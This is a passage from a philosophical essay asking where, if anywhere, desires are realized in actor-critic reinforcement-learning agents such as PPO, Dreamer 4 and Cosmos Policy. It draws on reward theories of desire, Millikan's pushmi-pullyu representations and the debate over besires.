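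Larger networks are harder to split into such pieces. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, analysed single weight matrices in models with up to 8 billion weights. They gave a language model four examples of text on which one piece was active and one example on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix from a 2-billion-weight model, it succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% with Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which is no better than guessing. But Cao and colleagues left out the training objective that makes pieces removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. There is therefore less reason to expect that their pieces can be removed independently, even though they are easier to interpret.

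Nobody appears to have published a study that applies learned masks, module detection or parameter decomposition to an actor and critic on one trunk. Parameter decomposition might also need adapting first. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and their method identifies parts largely by when they are idle. During training, however, an actor and critic both run at every step. A commenter in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* wrote that the method should in theory be able to separate two circuits that are always active, but that it is unclear whether it can yet do so in practice. One solution might be to require only the policy to stay the same on some inputs and only the value estimate on others. Parts that serve only one function would then be idle about half the time.

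The search might also turn up parts that don't match the roles. In *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026), the designers built an agent whose action and value estimate are both weighted sums:

action = Σ G_k Y_k
value = Σ G_k φ_k

Each Y_k is a basic way of acting, each φ_k is the matching value function, and the same goal-dependent weights G_k appear in both sums. Changing φ_1 alters only the value estimate, so the critic can be modified separately, but setting G_1 to zero removes a way of acting together with its value. Someone who took this agent apart without knowing its design could reasonably divide it into skills, one for each k, that each include part of the actor and part of the critic. An ordinary trunk might have learned a similar arrangement, with one part for dodging enemies and another for reaching the exit, each contributing to both the move and the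 value estimate.

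## What the results imply about where a desire is realized

Suppose an agent like the Procgen one has learned to collect keys, and someone claims that it wants keys. Whether that desire has a location depends on which role the right theory of desire picks out, and on how we decide what fills that role. The table below applies five criteria to four cases. Each cell shows whether the actor, the critic and any world model count as distinct. "Untested" means that nobody appears to have published the test for that agent.

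| Criterion | Shared PPO agent in training | The same agent deployed | Dreamer 4 | Cosmos Policy (one checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only the heads | Only the heads | Only the heads | No |
| Trained function | Heads yes, trunk no | Heads yes, trunk no | Value errors train only the value head; the actor and world model share the transformer | No |
| Use function | Yes | Actor only; nothing uses the value estimate | Yes, while it trains on imagined play | Yes when planning, less clearly in direct control |
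| Readout subspace | Untested, but almost certain at the last layer | Untested, but almost certain at the last layer | Untested | Untested; there are no heads to compare |
| Intervention | Heads yes, trunk untested | Heads yes, trunk untested | World model survives removal of the other two; inside the transformer, untested | Untested |

The PPO agent has no world model, so its columns compare only the actor and the critic. Its value head passes the intervention test because deleting it doesn't change the current policy. During training, though, deleting it would change what the actor learns next.

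The results depend more on the criterion than on the agent. Counting weights reveals at most a few distinct heads in any column, but looking at use reveals separate components in three of the four columns. The two PPO columns differ in only one row because switching off learning changes how the program uses the value estimate but not the weights or their history.

Most of the gaps are in the bottom two rows, the ones that could show whether a trunk divides internally. Dreamer 4 would be harder to test than the PPO agent because Hafner and colleagues gave it policy and reward heads that are small networks with their own layers. The directions that change a head's output may therefore vary from one moment to the next. Testing Cosmos Policy would require comparing the directions that change one frame with those that change another.

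Four positions on desire are open to someone looking at this table:

- The roles are distinct, and their realizers overlap.
- The trunk is a single realizer that fills several roles.
- Only the whole agent has the desire, and no component realizes it.
- No state in the agent is discrete enough to be a desire.

### Overlapping realizers, or one trunk with several jobs

The overlap position needs the least support. It follows from sorting parts by use and from a weak reading of "distinct", under which two committees that share eight members are still two committees. Results from the untested cells can't refute it, because it allows any degree of entanglement in the trunk.

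The same kind of overlap may also occur in the brain. Pober reports that Schroeder identifies the reward system with a circuit that includes the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and that Schroeder thinks these structures help both to compute reward and to produce movement. Other researchers dispute whether this circuit computes reward. People certainly have desires, and if Schroeder is right, their realizers of reward and action overlap.

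This position does little to narrow down where a desire is realized. In the Procgen agent, the critic contains 99.4% of the weights and the actor 99.96%, so "the desire is in the critic" may be true but nearly useless for finding it. A more precise answer would need the intervention tests that are missing from the table.

It seems more accurate to call the trunk the common part of two realizers than a single realizer with two roles, like a person who is both the treasurer and the secretary of a club. Although the heads have so few weights that leaving them out may seem justified, both roles depend on them. The trunk of the PPO agent only produces 256 numbers, and a head has to process these to produce a preference among moves or an estimate of reward. If an engineer replaced both heads with random weights, the trunk would be intact but neither role would be filled.

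Cosmos Policy suits this position better because it has no heads to leave out. A defender of overlap could still point out that a realizer can be a state of the network as well as a part of it. The network is in one state when it generates actions from the current camera views, and in another when it generates a value from a finished plan.

The single-realizer position also raises a problem for the method that led to the reward theory, which is to look for the natural kind behind each mental concept. Pober describes Paul Griffiths's argument that "emotion" covers very different kinds of system, and so should be treated like "jade", a word that turned out to name two minerals. The trunk presents the opposite problem, because if one state were both the agent's desire for the key and its belief about how much reward the key will bring, scientists might need one concept where people now use two.

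### The whole agent, or no desire at all

The whole-agent position doesn't need any of the five criteria. It fits theories on which an agent has a desire if it is disposed to act in certain ways, or if an interpreter could make good sense of its behaviour by ascribing the desire to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing* that such theories require no particular internal structure. They add that, on some of these theories, a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals.

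All four columns then get much the same treatment. If the PPO agent wants keys while it is training, it still wants them just after someone switches off learning, because it would make the same moves. This avoids the implication, which some may find odd, that a desire could vanish because a program stopped using a number.

The position conflicts with overlap only if the whole-agent theorist adds that no component realizes the desire. Without that addition, Juan the dancer wants a smile, and his basal ganglia may realize his desire even though they don't want anything. The addition is hard to justify from behaviour alone. It also conflicts with representationalism, the view that beliefs and desires are internal representations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the estimate that probably most contemporary philosophers of mind hold some version of this view about belief.

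The last position draws on Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument about belief. It needs a demanding criterion, under which a desire must be able to have an effect on one occasion while the agent's other desires have none. The table offers it little support so far, because nobody has run the tests it depends on. The use function row even counts against it, at least for roles, because the program determines whether the value estimate contributed to a given choice.

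The position is stronger when it concerns particular desires. In the game that rewards both coins and keys, for example, separating the actor from the critic would not separate a desire for coins from a desire for keys. By contrast, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is language agents, which combine a language model with text files. The designers of one agent wrote the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party into its description, and someone could delete that sentence and leave the agent's other goals in place. Nobody knows whether anything in a PPO trunk can be removed nearly as separately.

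Dreamer 4 is an intermediate case. Its policy head and reward head both receive tokens that carry a label for the current task, so an engineer can switch the agent to another task without changing any weights. If the label is part of what realizes the desire, desires for different tasks are easy to tell apart. But desires for different things within one task raise the same problem as the coins and keys.

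### A state that moves the actor

On an action-based theory, a desire must be a state that gets the agent to act. On the simplest version, a disposition to collect keys is enough, and the policy realizes it. Every column contains a policy, so on this version every column has a candidate, and the critic matters only as part of the agent's history.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant on which desires have the function of producing actions, whether or not they dispose the agent to act. This moves the question from use function to trained function. Suppose a direction in the trunk came to steer the agent towards keys, and an engineer then damaged the policy head so that the direction no longer did so. The desire is gone on the simple version, which requires a disposition to act, but on the variant the trunk may still contain it, because the policy loss shaped that direction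 to produce those moves.

Butlin mentions a more specific function of desires, causing motivation in combination with beliefs. The PPO agent does not easily meet this condition, because it goes from screen to move in one pass, with no obvious point at which a desire could combine with a belief. Cosmos Policy comes closer when it plans. Its prediction of where a series of actions would lead resembles a belief, and the value estimate used to rank the series resembles a desire, so an action-based theorist has some reason to look for the desire in the critic in this case.

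The philosopher Peter Carruthers's account of desire in *Pleasure and Desire* fits this contrast. He says a desire includes an urge to move, which leads to action unless something inhibits it, and a valence, which is a component of felt goodness or badness. The valence is the part that enters directly into decisions. The policy output is a little like the urge, and a value estimate that ranks plans is a little like the valence, though this doesn't imply that the agent feels it. If desires have these two parts, it is a mistake to ask which single component contains a desire, and an agent that acts straight from its policy has at most half of what a desire requires.

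### Looking for whatever computes reward

The reward theory shifts the focus away from the actor, because it requires the agent's representation of the key to help produce a learning signal. When the PPO agent picks up a key, the game's program adds to the score, and this increase enters the learning signal δ as the reward r. The network separately detects the key in the pixels, and this detection affects δ only through the value estimates.

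A reward theorist could therefore count the part of the game program that computes r as part of the agent, although engineers normally treat it as part of the environment. The alternative is to accept that a representation can contribute through the critic's estimates, which leads towards Pober's revised theory that desires are states that predict reward.

The original and revised theories differ on cases like Pober's example of Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them to be polite and loves them. Her reward system was presumably ready to respond to them before she tried them, so the original theory seems to imply that she wanted them all along. On the revised theory, she wants them only once she expects to enjoy them.

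An agent could be in the same situation. Suppose a game contains a gem worth 10 points that the agent has never encountered. The reward program has a line that would reward the agent for getting the gem, but the critic has learned nothing about it. The original theory, with the reward program included, implies that the agent already wants the gem, while the revised theory implies that it doesn't.

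The two versions also differ on mistaken predictions. In chronic addiction, as Pober interprets the neuroscience, the brain consistently predicts more reward from the drug than the drug brings. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this as a faulty prediction that leaves the person's desires unchanged, whereas on Pober's theory the desire consists in the prediction. Similarly, if a critic always expected 3 points from a key that brings 1, the desire for keys would be stronger only on Pober's theory.

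Philosophers wrote both versions with organisms in mind, and it isn't settled what, if anything, the reward function of reinforcement learning corresponds to in people. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) treats this as an open puzzle.

### A student's argument that actor-critic agents have desires

Few people have applied the reward theory directly to an actor-critic agent. Tan (2019), in *Can Machines Have Desires?*, applied it to an agent that balances a pole on a cart, and concluded that the agent can plausibly be said to have desires. This is an undergraduate thesis, so its conclusion carries little authority, but readers can judge the argument on its merits.

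Tan starts from the requirement that an agent represent something as a reward. To decide what the agent represents, Tan uses Shea's theory, which has three conditions. The agent must reliably produce some outcome in varied circumstances, a process such as learning must explain why it does, and the agent must exploit a correlation between an internal quantity and something in the world. Tan argues that the pole-balancer meets all three, since it keeps the pole up whichever way the pole tips, learned to do so from feedback, and succeeds because its internal quantities track reward.

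The number r is a reward because of its place in the agent's learning calculation, not because engineers call it one. Tan's simplified learning signal is r − V, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat an action when r is higher than expected. If the signal were V − r, the agent would come to prefer actions that turned out worse than expected.

This last step is convincing and is a good example of sorting by use, but the conclusion needs more support. At best, the argument shows that r represents how much reward the agent received. A desire is for something, such as an upright pole, and the argument does not show that the agent represents the upright pole as what brings the reward.

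The critic in Tan's agent estimates the reward for each available action, and these estimates directly influence which action the actor picks at every step. An action-based theory and the revised reward theory could therefore locate the desire in the same state. A PPO agent never uses its value estimates to choose a move, so the two theories locate its desire in different states.

### The reward head in Dreamer 4

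During imagined play in Dreamer 4, the game program isn't running, so a reward head inside the network supplies the rewards. It takes as input the agent tokens, which draw on the transformer's representation of the scene and the task. The training program adds up the predicted rewards, uses the value head to estimate rewards beyond the end of the imagined sequence, and trains the policy on the result. So if the transformer represents a diamond, that representation can contribute to a learning signal through the reward r itself. This is very close to what the original reward theory requires.

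One objection to placing a desire in the reward head is that the head only predicts rewards. Hafner and colleagues trained it to match the reward labels attached to recordings, so its trained function is to describe what the labels would be. But when the policy trains on imagined play, there are no labels to compare the head's output with. If the head gave gold the reward meant for diamonds, the policy would learn to dig for gold, and nothing in that phase of training would correct the error. The head's use function is therefore to determine what counts as a reward. A reward theorist who wants to place a desire there has to explain why use should outweigh training.

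The head also makes the two versions of the reward theory harder to separate, because it predicts both current and future rewards, with one output layer for the current step and one for each of the next eight. Under the original theory, the desire would be realized in the first output, while under the revised theory it would more likely be realized in the later outputs or in the value head, which predicts much further ahead.

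Oddly, the policy learns only from whether each advantage is positive or negative, not from its size. Hafner and colleagues chose this method so that tasks with large rewards wouldn't dominate the others. Because a huge success and a slight one reinforce the policy equally, the strength of reinforcement can't be used to measure the strength of a desire.

Dreamer 4 also shows how far the two theories of desire can diverge. Its policy first learned to imitate human players, and during imagined play a penalty keeps it close to a frozen copy of the imitation policy. Suppose the players had a habit of jumping as they walked. The agent would probably jump too, though no reward depended on it. A simple action-based theory implies that it would want to jump, whereas the reward theory implies that it would jump without wanting to, as Radioman turns on radios.

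The reward head can't recognize a diamond without the transformer, which also serves the actor, the critic and the world model. If the desire is in the reward head, then the head and the parts of the transformer it depends on realize the desire together. After training, the agent no longer needs the head's output to play, so the same question about deployment arises for the reward theory here as with PPO.

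### States that describe and direct at once

Under each theory so far, the desire belongs to one role or another, but a single trunk state that informs both the value estimate and the move might fill both roles. Philosophers discuss such cases in terms of direction of fit, which Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated with a grocery list. If a shopping list doesn't match what is in the bag, the bag is wrong, but if the list is an inventory of what someone bought, the list is wrong. Desires are usually compared to the shopping list and beliefs to the inventory.

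Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some representations both describe the world and direct behaviour, and names them after the two-headed animal in *Doctor Dolittle*. When a hen finds food, it makes a call that brings its chicks running. The call describes the situation, since it works properly only if there is food, and it directs the chicks, since its function is to get them to come and eat. The call leads straight to the behaviour, without the chicks first forming a belief about food and combining it with a desire to eat to infer what to do.

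Whether a representation both describes and directs depends on how it is used. There is evidence that when a bee watches another's dance, it marks the nectar's location on an inner map. If the bee uses the mark only to fly there, then on Millikan's account the mark both describes where the nectar is and directs the bee to it. The case for this would be weaker if the bee could also use the mark for other purposes.

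Suppose that one direction in a PPO agent's trunk becomes active when a key is within reach, and that its activity raises both the value estimate and the probability of moving towards the key. This looks a lot like the hen's call, because the activity varies with the agent's surroundings, changes the agent's moves without any intervening inference, and was shaped by both the value loss and the policy loss. After deployment it resembles the bee's mark even more closely, because it is then used only to steer the agent.

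A world model makes it less plausible that the shared trunk's representations have directive content. Dreamer 4's transformer has to predict what would follow from any action, so its representation of a key isn't tied to picking the key up. Millikan and David Papineau both hold that a state loses its directive content when it is no longer dedicated to particular behaviour.

This reading may be too broad, because it may apply to every representation. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that it does if one accepts the rest of Millikan's theory. On that theory, every representation has a consumer, a system that uses it to do something. The condition under which the consumer succeeds gives the representation a descriptive content. But the consumer also has to produce some effect, and Artiga argues that this effect gives every representation a directive content.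 No representation could then be a pure belief or a pure desire. Millikan has replied that the argument misunderstands her position.

The label "directive" could easily be applied too widely in neural networks, because the policy head is a consumer of everything in the trunk that affects it, including a first-layer unit that detects edges. Artiga considers limiting directive content to states with a tight link to specific behaviour, and argues that this doesn't rescue the theory. The restriction still suggests a useful test for a trunk. A researcher could increase the activity along the key direction in thousands of recorded situations. If this nearly always made the agent more likely to approach the key, whichever move that took, there would be some reason to call the direction directive. Increasing the activity of an edge detector would presumably affect the agent's moves in many different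 ways.

Another difficulty is that Millikan doesn't regard these two-sided representations as just a description plus a directive. If the value head reads one direction in the trunk and the policy head reads an orthogonal one, the trunk contains two separate states, even if the same units carry both. So we need to know which directions the heads read before we can say how many states there are.

Even a clear case of a two-sided representation might not be a desire. Millikan counts desires as purely directive, and considers two-sided representations more primitive than either beliefs or desires. If the PPO agent's trunk contained only two-sided representations, her view would suggest that the agent is guided by its surroundings but has no desires. That would support the fourth position for a different reason.

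Millikan thinks that human intentions both describe what a person will do and direct them to do it. Someone who intends to go to the shop at noon can use that intention to predict where they will be and plan around it. The action frame has a similar double role when Cosmos Policy plans. The network takes the frame as a description of what the robot will do and predicts the result, and the robot can then use the same frame as a set of commands. If the robot rejects a plan, though, that plan's frame never directs anything.

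The learning signal δ may be a better example than any trunk feature. Tan, again following Shea, argues that it both indicates whether the reward was higher or lower than expected and instructs the agent how to adjust its estimate. Ward (2026) complains that philosophers have focused on representations of what the world is like and neglected others, such as error signals and motor commands. But δ directs learning, so it wouldn't count as a desire on a theory that requires desires to move the actor.

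### Could a trunk feature be a besire?

A related debate in moral philosophy concerns "besires", states that would be both beliefs and desires. Many philosophers think that a belief can't move anyone to act without a separate desire. Others think that judging an act to be right can be enough, and one way to defend this is to say that the judgement is itself a besire.

Michael Smith objected that such a state would be incoherent. A belief that the door is shut tends to disappear when one sees that it is open, while a desire for it to be shut tends to persist, and a single state can't do both. But this rules out only a state that is both a belief and a desire with the same content. Margaret Little and others have replied that one state could have two contents, as the hen's call does. The key direction in the trunk could represent a key as within reach and prompt the agent to pick it up. The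 activity stops when the key disappears from the screen, which is not incoherent.

A more practical objection is that the belief can persist without the motivation. Someone who is exhausted or depressed may still believe that they ought to help a friend but feel no inclination to do it, which suggests that the belief and the motivation are separate states even when they occur together. An engineer could produce something similar in the agent by editing the policy head so that the key direction no longer affects its output. The value estimate would still rise when a key came within reach, but the agent would no longer move towards it.

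A defender of besires could answer that this edit changes what uses the state, not the state itself, and that the key direction still has the trained function of steering the agent. A fairer test would change the trunk's activations but not the heads. If some change to the key-related activity removed its effect on the moves but kept its effect on the value estimate, there would be good reason to count two states.

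Such a change is possible unless the key affects the policy and the value estimate through readout directions that are the same or exactly opposite. In a layer of 256 units, this would hardly happen by chance, so finding the two directions closely aligned in a trained agent would be real evidence that a single state does both jobs. Their alignment would be fairly easy to measure at the last layer of a PPO agent, once someone had found how the trunk responds to keys.
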